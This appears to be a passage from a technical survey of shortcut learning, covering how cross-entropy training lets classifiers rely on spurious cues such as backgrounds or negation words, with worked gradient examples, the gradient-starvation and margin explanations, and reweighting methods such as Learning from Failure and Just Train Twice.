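# Right answers for wrong reasons: what a training loss misses, from image classifiers to outcome-rewarded language models

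## Shortcuts, and how a loss trains a model

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Suppose one learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds using labelled photographs, and most of the waterbirds in those photographs are on water. The classifier may learn to label any picture with water in it "waterbird". It will then label a gull over the sea correctly and a gull in a forest wrongly. This is called shortcut learning. The model gets its training examples right by using a cue that usually accompanies the right answer, without learning the property the task is about. Shortcut learning is hard to correct because training changes a model mainly in response to its errors, and the model makes no error on the gull over the sea.

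Reliance on shortcuts is older than computers. It is also called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that appeared to understand human language. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse was relying on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see their faces.

### What training does

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes a picture and outputs a probability for each possible label. A loss turns that output into a single number, which is low when the model gave the correct label a high probability. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's probability. For a picture of a waterbird, the loss is about 0.01 if the model gives "waterbird" a probability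 of 99%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%.

The gradient of the loss records, for every parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Training software computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch. Standard training repeats this many times, with the aim of making the average loss over the whole training set as small as possible. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, write the quantity to minimise as

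*J*(θ) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*; θ),

where θ stands for the parameters, *n* for the number of training examples, and ℓ for the loss on the example with input *xᵢ* and label *yᵢ*. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

The loss compares the model's output with the label and doesn't measure how the model got from the picture to that output. Suppose two classifiers both put 99% on "waterbird" for the same photograph, one because of the shape of the bill and the other because of the waves. Both have a loss of 0.01 on that photograph, and the gradient from it is small for both. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out, the model also receives no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird, only images and labels.

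### Aligned and conflicting examples

A core feature is the property a task is about, and a shortcut is any other cue that predicts the label in the training data. If the task is to classify birds, the core feature is the bird itself and the background can be a shortcut. Which is which depends on what people want from the model, and can't be determined from the pixels alone. Someone might want to classify the same pictures by habitat, which would make the background the core feature and the bird the shortcut.

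The shortcut gives the right answer on aligned examples, such as a waterbird on water, and the wrong one on conflicting examples, such as a waterbird in a forest. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) call these "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" examples.

Researchers also divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut. For example, two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group. It is the usual measure in this field because a model can fail on a small group with almost no effect on its average accuracy.

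### Four datasets

Much of the research on shortcuts reuses a few datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, put three of them in the form that later researchers adopted.

Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of an existing photo collection and pasted onto new backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. The shortcut is gender, since few of the blond people are men. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word in the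 hypothesis (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*), which tends to go with contradiction.

The table gives the size of each training set, its smallest group, and the test accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues measured after standard training.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Share of training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
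| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 0.9% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailed hypotheses with a negation word | 0.7% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The smallest group makes up about 1% of the training data in all three, so a model could get the whole group wrong and lose only about one percentage point of average accuracy.

By the end of training, these models also had at least 99.9% accuracy on the rare training examples that made up the worst group. On Waterbirds, the model reached this accuracy late in training. After one pass through the data, standard training had 86.2% of the training examples right overall, but only 7.1% in the worst group. After 300 passes, the model classified every training example correctly, yet it still misclassified 40% of new photographs from the worst group. It had probably memorised the exceptions, since a large network can fit a small number of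 them one by one and keep using the background rule for everything else.

The fourth dataset, Colored MNIST, adds colour to a standard collection of handwritten digits. It exists in two versions that are easy to mix up. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made a two-class version, with low digits (0 to 4) against high digits (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Then they coloured the images red or green so that colour matched the label for 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but only 10% of the test set. A model trained in the standard way reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A model that saw only grey images reached 73.0% on the test set. In this version, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so relying on colour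 lowers the training loss.

Nam and colleagues' version keeps all ten digits and gives each a usual colour, which holds for between 95% and 99.5% of the training images. The labels are not scrambled, so a model could in principle get every image right from shape alone. Standard training does not produce such a model. On test images where colour and digit are unrelated, accuracy was 77.6% when 95% of the training images had the usual colour and 35.3% when 99.5% did. When Nam and colleagues swapped the roles, making colour the label and the digit the potential shortcut, accuracy stayed at 99.97%. On their reading, a cue that correlates with the label does harm only when the network learns it more easily than the core feature.

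### Two tests in language

Some of the clearest evidence comes from natural language inference, largely because of how people made the data. For MultiNLI and an older collection, SNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Each label describes how a hypothesis relates to its premise, so without the premises the classifier should have scored close to what always choosing the most common label would score, which is 34% on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI. It scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

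The workers' habits explain a good deal of this. Many of them added a negation to write a contradiction, and a purpose to write a neutral sentence, as when a woman sells bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". For entailment, they often seem to have just deleted words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, against 0.2% of the rest. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a model that saw only the hypotheses on ten datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and on one of those six it beat every result published at the time.

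A hypothesis-only score shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not whether models that read both sentences use it. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had been right. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. This gap suggests that the full models use the shortcut, although the second group may also be harder for legitimate reasons.

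McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set, HANS, in which a model that follows any of three suspected rules will fail on predictable examples. The broadest rule, lexical overlap, is that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. By that rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" wrongly entails "The doctor paid the actor". A narrower rule is that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced". The narrowest is that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept". For each rule, the researchers wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples per template, 30,000 in all.

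BERT, a leading language model at the time, was trained on MultiNLI and scored 84% on its test set. On HANS it scored 95%, 99% and 98% where the three rules give the right answer, and 16%, 4% and 16% where they give the wrong one. Guessing would have scored 50%. Three other models did no better overall.

Confusing sentences probably don't explain BERT's failures on HANS. Crowd workers did find HANS harder than MultiNLI, with 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), and three linguists scored 97%. BERT could also learn the task. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, its scores rose to about 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI score barely changed. MultiNLI had too few counterexamples. It contains 2,158 cases that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, and 133 of those 261 have a negation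 in the premise only, which gives the model another shortcut. Because the rule is right so often, they write, the loss "provides little incentive" to learn anything more general. Adding examples had limits too. When they left out the passive sentences that do entail their hypotheses in one run, BERT got none of those right, probably because every passive still in the added data was a case of non-entailment.

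The problem persists in newer models, at least small ones. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, and put negative training sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. With 99% of the training data formatted this way, Llama's accuracy on ordinary sentences was 49.0%, down from 93.2% with no such formatting. Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because every run used the same random seed, and Llama scored 69.6% at the same 99% in a separate comparison. The effect was smaller when the shortcut was word overlap in MultiNLI: Llama scored 95.8% on examples that fit the shortcut and 81.1% on a balanced set.

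### Why an ordinary test misses it

To check a model, developers usually set aside a random part of the data before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. This can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a shortcut, because a random split leaves the shortcut as reliable in the test set as in the training set. On Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background would score 95% on such a test, close to the 97.3% average in the table. The same rule would score 50% on a test set with each kind of bird spread evenly over both backgrounds.

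*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules correctly classify both the training set and a test set sampled the same way: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A small network trained on these images used location, and its accuracy dropped to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere.

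Arjovsky and colleagues add that shuffling destroys useful evidence. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference suggests that grass is not part of being a cow. Pooling the pictures before splitting them hides that difference. Researchers can instead build a test set that breaks the correlation, like HANS or the evenly mixed Waterbirds test set, but they first have to suspect the particular shortcut.

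### Wrong, lucky, and right by a bad rule

If the model gives the correct label a low probability, the loss is high, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters to raise that probability.

A right answer by luck has no dependable connection to the input. A classifier that guesses between two equally common labels will be right on about half of its photographs, and on any one of those its answer looks the same as knowledge. Over a thousand photographs the luck evens out, the score settles near 50%, and an ordinary test exposes the guessing. (A single answer from a language model can be lucky too, for instance when two slips in a calculation cancel out.)

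Unlike a lucky guess, the background rule gets every gull over the sea right for the same reason: it labels any bird over water a waterbird. Its score stays high as long as new photographs come from the same source as the old ones, but it fails when a waterbird is on land or a landbird is over water. The rule's consistency is also why training finds it. Lucky guesses on scattered examples pull the parameters in no consistent direction, whereas a step towards the background rule lowers the loss on thousands of examples at once, because the background matches the bird in all of them. Once the loss on those examples is close to zero, they have little further effect on the parameters.

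## Why a correctly predicted example stops teaching, 2018 to 2023

Under cross-entropy, the gradient from each example is the gap between the predicted probability and the label, multiplied by how strongly each feature appears in the example. When the prediction is nearly perfect, that gap is close to zero, so the example barely changes the model's weights, however informative its features are. From 2018 onwards, researchers worked out how this affects features a model has not yet learned, but they disagree about how much of shortcut learning it explains.

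### The residual

The simplest two-class model describes a photograph by a few numbers, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, which are its features. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a logit,

*f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …,

and then converts the logit into a probability of "waterbird":

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*f*)).

A logit of 0 means 50%, a logit of 4 means 98.2%, and a logit of −4 means 1.8%. If the label *y* is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, the cross-entropy loss is

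ℓ = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*).

The chain rule shows how this loss responds to a single weight, *wⱼ*. The derivative of the logit with respect to *wⱼ* is just *xⱼ*. The derivative of *p* with respect to *f* is *p*(1 − *p*), which cancels the fractions that come from the logarithms, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is simply *p* − *y*. Multiplying the two gives

∂ℓ/∂*wⱼ* = (*p* − *y*) *xⱼ*.

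Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to (*y* − *p*) *xⱼ*, where *y* − *p* is the residual. For a photograph of a waterbird, the residual is 0.99 if the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 1%, 0.5 at 50%, and 0.01 at 99%. A photograph classified correctly at 99% therefore moves the weights one fiftieth as much as one at 50%.

The same residual multiplies every feature in the photograph, so if the water behind the bird is enough on its own to bring the residual close to zero, the update to the weight for the bird's shape shrinks too. This also happens in deep networks, where the derivative of the logit with respect to each parameter takes the place of *xⱼ* and the same residual multiplies every derivative.

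### A worked example

Suppose the model has only two features. The core feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the shortcut is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. Of 100 training photographs, 95 are aligned, meaning the two features have the same sign, and 5 are conflicting.

At the start, both weights are zero, so every prediction is 50% and every residual has a size of 0.5. Each photograph pulls the core weight up by 0.5, for a total of 50. Landbirds also pull it up, because their residual and their feature are both negative. The aligned photographs pull the shortcut weight up by 47.5 and the conflicting ones pull it down by 2.5, for a net pull of 45.

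Suppose the model learns the background first, so the shortcut weight grows while the core weight is still zero. Real networks often do this when the shortcut is the simpler or stronger signal. If the background feature were ±10 instead of ±1, for instance, its weight would get a gradient ten times as large, and each change in that weight would move the logit ten times as far. The shortcut's part of the logit would grow 100 times as fast.

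The shortcut weight *w* settles where the two kinds of photograph balance:

95 / (1 + *e*^*w*) = 5 / (1 + *e*^(−*w*)).

The solution is *w* = log 19, or about 2.94. The model then assigns 95% probability to the bird associated with the background, which is exactly how often that association holds.

| | Photographs | Size of each residual | Pull on shortcut weight | Pull on core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
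| Aligned | 95 | 0.05 | +4.75 | +4.75 |
| Conflicting | 5 | 0.95 | −4.75 | +4.75 |
| Total | 100 | | 0 | +9.5 |

The pulls from the 95 aligned photographs and the 5 exceptions cancel on the shortcut weight but add up on the core weight. The total pull on the core weight has dropped from 50 to 9.5, and the 5 exceptions now supply half of it. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives the general rule. If a share *q* of the examples is aligned, the shortcut's logit settles at log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), and the gradient on the core feature shrinks to 4*q*(1 − *q*) times its value without the correlation. That factor is 0.19 when 95% are aligned and about 0.04 when 99% are.

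In a model this simple, a weaker pull only causes a delay. The core weight keeps growing and eventually decides every prediction. As it grows, the best value for the shortcut weight falls towards half of log 19 (about 1.5), so it never reaches zero.

The problem is much worse if all 100 photographs are aligned, because nothing pulls the shortcut weight down and it keeps growing. At a logit of 4, each residual is 0.018 and the total pull on the core weight is about 1.8. At a logit of 8, the total is about 0.03, so moving the core weight by a given amount takes more than fifty times as many steps, even though the photographs show the birds as clearly as they did at the start.

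### Large gradients early, small ones later

Aligned examples have a large effect on a model early in training, which is how it acquires the shortcut.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, solved the equations for a small network under strong simplifying assumptions and got an S-shaped learning curve. Learning is slow while the weights are small, then fast, then slow again as the residuals shrink. It never fully stops, because the residual under cross-entropy never reaches zero. They contrast this with the older hinge loss, whose gradient on the logit stays constant in size until the logit reaches 1 and is zero after that.

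Measurements on standard datasets fit this time course. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) tracked predictions for landbirds on land in the Waterbirds data and found that the background's contribution to the logit settled much faster than the bird's. On a two-class set of coloured digits, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the network learned colour quickly at first, while the digit became dominant only later.

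Qiu and colleagues built their inputs from strings of +1s and −1s, so they could control how hard each feature was to learn. In one task, the core feature was whether the number of −1s among ten positions was even or odd, and the shortcut was whether the number among four other positions was even or odd. The network learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more often right. But with an unlimited supply of fresh examples, it eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. When both features could be learned piece by piece, the network learned them side by side rather than in two separate stages.

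### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also named the problem "gradient starvation". They considered a class in which every example has one feature and only some examples have a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so the presence of either identifies the class. But as the network learns the first feature, the residual shrinks on every example that contains the second, leaving little gradient for learning the second.

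They proved a limit on how well the model can learn the second feature. If a tenth of the examples contain it, then when training stops, the logit for an input with only the second feature is at most a tenth of the logit for an input with only the first. A model that is 99.99% confident on the first feature is then at most 72% confident on the second. If one example in a hundred contains it, the limit is 52%, barely better than a coin toss. (The term has since acquired another meaning: *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) applies it to a method for training language models on rewards, in cases where all the sampled answers to a question pass or all fail.)

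To test the idea on real images, the researchers brightened the dogs and darkened the cats in a set of photographs, then trained an ordinary deep network to tell them apart. It scored 100% on test images altered the same way but 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The network had clearly relied on brightness and little else. The researchers attributed this to frequency, since the altered brightness appeared in every picture, unlike features such as whiskers. But brightness is also very easy to detect, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

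Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a more general theory in *Gradient Starvation*. Their simplest demonstration uses two crescent-shaped classes of points on a plane. In one version, a straight line can't separate the classes, and a small network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. In the other, a slight shift opens a narrow gap between the classes. The network can then reach nearly zero loss from the horizontal coordinate, and it learns almost nothing from the vertical one. Neither longer training nor several common remedies for overfitting changed this.

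Their formal definition compares finished models. One feature starves another if making the first stronger would lower the trained model's response to the second. In symbols, feature 1 starves feature 2 if

d*z*₂\* / d(*s*₁²) < 0,

where *s*₁ is the strength of feature 1 and *z*₂\* is the response to feature 2 at the end of training. They prove that a stronger feature starves a weaker one under these conditions:

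- The network is so wide that its output is close to a linear function of its parameters.
- It learns two classes with cross-entropy and a slight penalty on large weights (weight decay).
- The two features overlap a little, so that an example with mostly one of them has a trace of the other.

A "feature" in this theorem is a mathematical direction in which training can change the network's outputs. It need not correspond to anything a person would call colour or shape, so the theorem supports the everyday account in those terms but doesn't quite prove it.

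### Spectral decoupling

Halfway through training, a model can lower the loss on an example in two ways. It can become more confident in a feature it already uses, or it can learn a new one. Pezeshki and colleagues wanted to make the first option less attractive, so they dropped weight decay and added a penalty on the size of the logits. With labels written as +1 and −1, the quantity to minimise becomes

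Σ log(1 + *e*^(−*yᵢfᵢ*)) + (λ/2) Σ *fᵢ*²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this spectral decoupling, because in their theory it removes the term through which one feature's learning affects another's.

Colour is misleading in the test set of the two-class Colored MNIST. Standard training scored 23.7% on this set and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, not far below the 73.0% of a model trained only on grey images. Invariant risk minimisation, the method Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset for, scored 67.1%. Unlike spectral decoupling, which worked on the pooled images, it requires knowing which of the two training sets each image came from.

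The network still used colour when trained with the penalty. On blank images with colour but no digit, the standard and penalised models both scored 9.4%, so both followed the misleading cue. The standard model's confidence in these answers was complete, while the penalised model's was much lower. When the image also contained a digit, the digit's shape could outweigh the colour in the penalised model.

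On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

Pezeshki and colleagues state a caveat about tuning for both results. For Colored MNIST they chose the settings of every method by looking at the test environment, which a developer could not normally do, and they ask readers to treat the result only as a probe of what the penalty can do. They switched the penalty on at step 450, which was also when ordinary overfitting began, so a developer might be able to find the right moment without the test environment. For CelebA they used a variant that pulls the logits towards a target value, with a separate target and strength for each of the two classes, and they chose the four values that gave the best worst-group accuracy.

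### A preference for large margins

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation. In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label, so a model could drive the loss to zero using the bird alone. They ask why training still produces models that rely on the background.

They reproduced the puzzle in a linear model. Each example has a core feature that always equals the label (+1 or −1), a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, and 298 noise values. They trained on 1,000 examples and tested on data where the shortcut agrees only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model had 100% training accuracy and a training loss of around a billionth, but less than 40% test accuracy. It used the shortcut for training examples where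 the shortcut agreed with the label, and memorised the others by their noise.

Their explanation uses the margin, which is the logit with its sign set so that positive values favour the correct label. If a linear model can separate the classes, long training with cross-entropy leads towards the solution that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. A rough calculation shows why this favours the shortcut. A core weight of 1 gives every example a margin of 1 and adds 1² = 1 to the sum. The shortcut is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 gives the aligned examples the same margin and adds only 0.01. The conflicting examples then have a margin of −1 and need another 2. If there are 10 of them, each with 1,000 noise values that identify it, weights on those values can supply the missing 2 for all ten and add only about 0.04. The shortcut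 plus memorisation therefore gives a sum of about 0.05, plus a little more to offset side effects on the other examples, compared with 1 for the core feature.

In their first theorem, Puli and colleagues prove that the model will almost certainly depend more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the conflicting examples are few, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is large enough. The model will then do no better than chance on new conflicting examples. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than there are training examples, when memorisation is usually less of a concern. Ordinary weight decay is a poor remedy because it strengthens the preference for small weights. In a version of the task with 800 dimensions, the best weight decay setting they report brought test accuracy to about 50%, and stronger settings lowered it.

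A second theorem shows that a linear classifier must use only the core feature if it gives every training example the same margin and there are more examples than dimensions. Puli and colleagues' remedy was therefore to design several losses that fall as the margin grows to a threshold and rise beyond it. Spectral decoupling is one such loss. In the worked example with λ = 0.1, the penalised loss on each photograph is lowest at a margin of about 1.6. The only weights that give all 100 photographs that margin are 1.6 on the core feature and 0 on the shortcut.

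They also compared the penalty with standard training, using a thorough search over learning rates and weight decay. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs. The third dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments to be classified as toxic or not, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. The "log penalty" is another of their losses, which grows more slowly with the size of the logit.

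| Dataset | Group labels available for tuning? | Standard training | Spectral decoupling | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Yes | 72.8% | 81.4% | 82.8% |
| CelebA | No | 57.5% | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Waterbirds | Yes | 70.8% | 80.5% | 78.2% |
| Waterbirds | No | 69.1% | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| CivilComments | Yes | 60.1% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| CivilComments | No | 60.7% | 67.8% | 66.8% |

The penalty helps in every row, but the gain on CelebA is about 9 points with group labels and 13 without, compared with 43 in the original experiment. Most of the difference comes from the baseline. On CelebA, changing only the learning rate and weight decay changed the result of standard training by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suspect that large values of both keep the margins from growing, which is what their losses are designed to do.

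### Where the two accounts differ

Both groups attribute the problem to cross-entropy, which keeps falling as a model grows more confident in answers that are already right, and both recommend penalising large logits. They disagree about why the model relies too little on the core feature. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that once the model learns a strong feature, too little gradient remains for it to learn a weaker one. Puli and colleagues think the model relies on the shortcut because combining it with a little memorisation is the easiest way to get large margins.

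Puli and colleagues object that the starvation theorem does not cover their linear task. The theorem requires training examples to have almost nothing in common, but two examples with the same label and the same large shortcut overlap heavily. Spectral decoupling works on the task anyway, so something other than the theorem must explain why. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that fading residuals are harmless. They fade in the linear task too, including those of the conflicting examples once the model has memorised them. In the worked example, the five exceptions supplied half of the remaining pull on the core weight. A model that used noise to memorise them would lose that half too.

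LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study fading without memorisation. They analyse a two-layer network that gets fresh examples at every step, so it cannot memorise them. The core feature, which determines the label, is whether two of the inputs differ, and a third input is a shortcut. At first both features grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start. Once the margins on the aligned examples become large, the core feature almost stops growing. They prove that the network still gets nearly all conflicting examples wrong after as much training as it would have needed to learn the task without the shortcut.

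The proof requires conflicting examples to be very rare, with their share shrinking towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with a larger share, the core feature overtook the shortcut later in training. Together with the results of Qiu and colleagues, this suggests that fading gradients mainly delay learning of the core feature as long as the model keeps seeing new conflicting examples. With a fixed training set, the model may memorise the few it has before the core feature catches up, and the delay can become permanent. These results leave open whether such a network lacks the core feature or has learned it but underuses it, which other researchers have tested directly.

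### Starvation as protection

Ignoring weaker features can be useful. Real data contain many accidental patterns that hold only in the training set, and a model that stops learning once it has a few strong features will pick up fewer of them. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggested that starvation might help explain why large networks perform well on new data, and they compared it to Occam's razor. Pezeshki and colleagues made the same conjecture for cases where the strongest features in training also hold in the test data.

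They illustrate the opposite case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every position in the book right by learning to follow the arrows. The book also contains all the information needed to learn chess, but once the network follows the arrows, it has hardly any loss left to learn from. They think the problem is that the network never learns chess, and that learning the arrows as well would do no harm.

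If starvation protects against overfitting, undoing it should lower accuracy somewhat on ordinary test data. The evidence is mixed. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, spectral decoupling barely changed ordinary test accuracy (92.9%, against 92.8% without it). Accuracy on images with small changes designed to fool the network rose from 30.1% to 67.7%. But a stronger penalty lowered ordinary accuracy, and on CelebA, average accuracy fell by three points even though accuracy for blond men rose substantially.

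## Using a model's errors to find what it ignores, 2020 onwards

A classifier that relies on the background gets waterbirds on land wrong, at least until it memorises them. Its mistakes early in training therefore roughly identify the photographs with misleading backgrounds, without anyone having to label the backgrounds. From 2020 onwards, researchers have used such mistakes to decide which examples to give more weight when training a second model.

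### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues started from how the loss changes during training. When colour is an easy shortcut for recognising digits, the loss on aligned images quickly falls to almost zero. The loss on conflicting images rises at first, and starts to fall only once the loss on aligned images is low. If the potential shortcut is harder to learn than the core feature, the two loss curves are almost the same.

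Their method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks side by side. The first should rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible, so it uses a different loss, generalised cross-entropy:

(1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*,

where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is *p*^*q* times the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy. Examples that the network already gets right therefore keep most of their pull, and examples it gets wrong lose much of theirs.

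In the worked example with 95 aligned and 5 conflicting photographs, the shortcut weight settled at 2.94 under ordinary cross-entropy while the core weight was still zero, and the model was 95% confident in the background. With *q* = 0.5, a conflicting photograph at that point has only 22% of the pull it had under cross-entropy (the square root of 0.05), while an aligned one has 97%. The shortcut weight then doubles to 5.89, and the confidence rises to 99.7%. The total pull on the core weight drops from 9.5 to about 0.5, so this network learns almost nothing about the bird.

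The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but multiplies the loss on each example by a weight,

*W* = *b* / (*b* + *d*),

where *b* is the first network's cross-entropy loss on that example and *d* is the second network's. Suppose the second network is still undecided and gives every label 50%, a loss of 0.69. If the first network gives a waterbird on land only a 5% probability of being a waterbird, its loss is 3.0 and the weight is 0.81. If it gives a waterbird on water 99%, the weight is 0.014.

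On Nam and colleagues' ten-digit Colored MNIST, where 99% of the training images had their digit's usual colour, this method raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0% on test images where colour and digit are unrelated. When they trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy, the second network reached only 49.9%. An ordinary network also partly learns the digits, so its errors are less informative about colour. On CelebA, accuracy on conflicting examples rose from 52.5% to 81.2% for hair colour and from 33.8% to 45.5% for heavy make-up.

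### Just Train Twice

The method of Liu and colleagues, Just Train Twice, is simpler, because the two models do not train at the same time and the first needs no special loss. It has four steps:

1. Train a first model in the standard way, but stop after a small number of passes through the data, *T*.
2. Collect the training examples that this model misclassifies. These are the error set, *E*.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in *E* λ times and every other example once.
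4. Train a final model on the new set in the standard way.

The final model therefore minimises

λ Σ ℓ(*x*, *y*; θ) over examples in *E* + Σ ℓ(*x*, *y*; θ) over all others.

The best settings were *T* = 60 and λ = 100 for Waterbirds, *T* = 1 and λ = 50 for CelebA, and *T* = 2 and λ = 6 for the two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The first model's training has to stop early because a fully trained network classifies every training example correctly, leaving the error set empty.

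The final model also needs regularisation. A weight of 100 multiplies an example's residual by 100, but the residual still shrinks towards zero once the model has memorised the example. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) point out that if a linear model can separate the classes, long training without regularisation leads to the same large-margin solution whatever the weights, as long as none is zero. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues used a weight decay 10,000 times the usual strength.

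### How well the methods work

Liu and colleagues compared both methods with two forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst part of the data instead of the average loss. One form, CVaR DRO, needs no group labels. At each step it trains only on the examples with the highest loss, for instance the worst 20%. The other, group DRO, minimises the highest of the groups' average losses, so it needs a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO fails if a network can fit its training data perfectly, because then no group has any loss left to reduce. On CelebA, group DRO's accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with ordinary settings, the same as with standard training, and 86.7% with strong weight decay.

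The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Liu and colleagues report.

| Method | Group labels in training? | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
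| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice reports that its method closes 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. The method lowers average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

These gains depend a good deal on how the baseline was tuned. Standard training scores 72.6% on Waterbirds in this table, compared with 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, because Liu and colleagues chose its settings and stopping point for worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues searched more thoroughly, trying 50 random combinations of settings per method and running each five times. Standard training then reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, against 85.6% for Just Train Twice. The two also tied on MultiNLI, and standard training was slightly ahead on CelebA, within the margin of error. Just Train Twice kept a clear lead only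 on CivilComments, 67.8% to 61.3%.

Idrissi and colleagues also tried sampling the classes equally often, which requires only the ordinary labels. This averaged 76.2% over the four datasets, compared with 74.1% for Just Train Twice and 80.5% for group DRO. Their results suggest that much of the advantage in the table came from tuning and from correcting an imbalance between the classes. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that existing methods help with only some kinds of imbalance between groups.

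### What the error set contains

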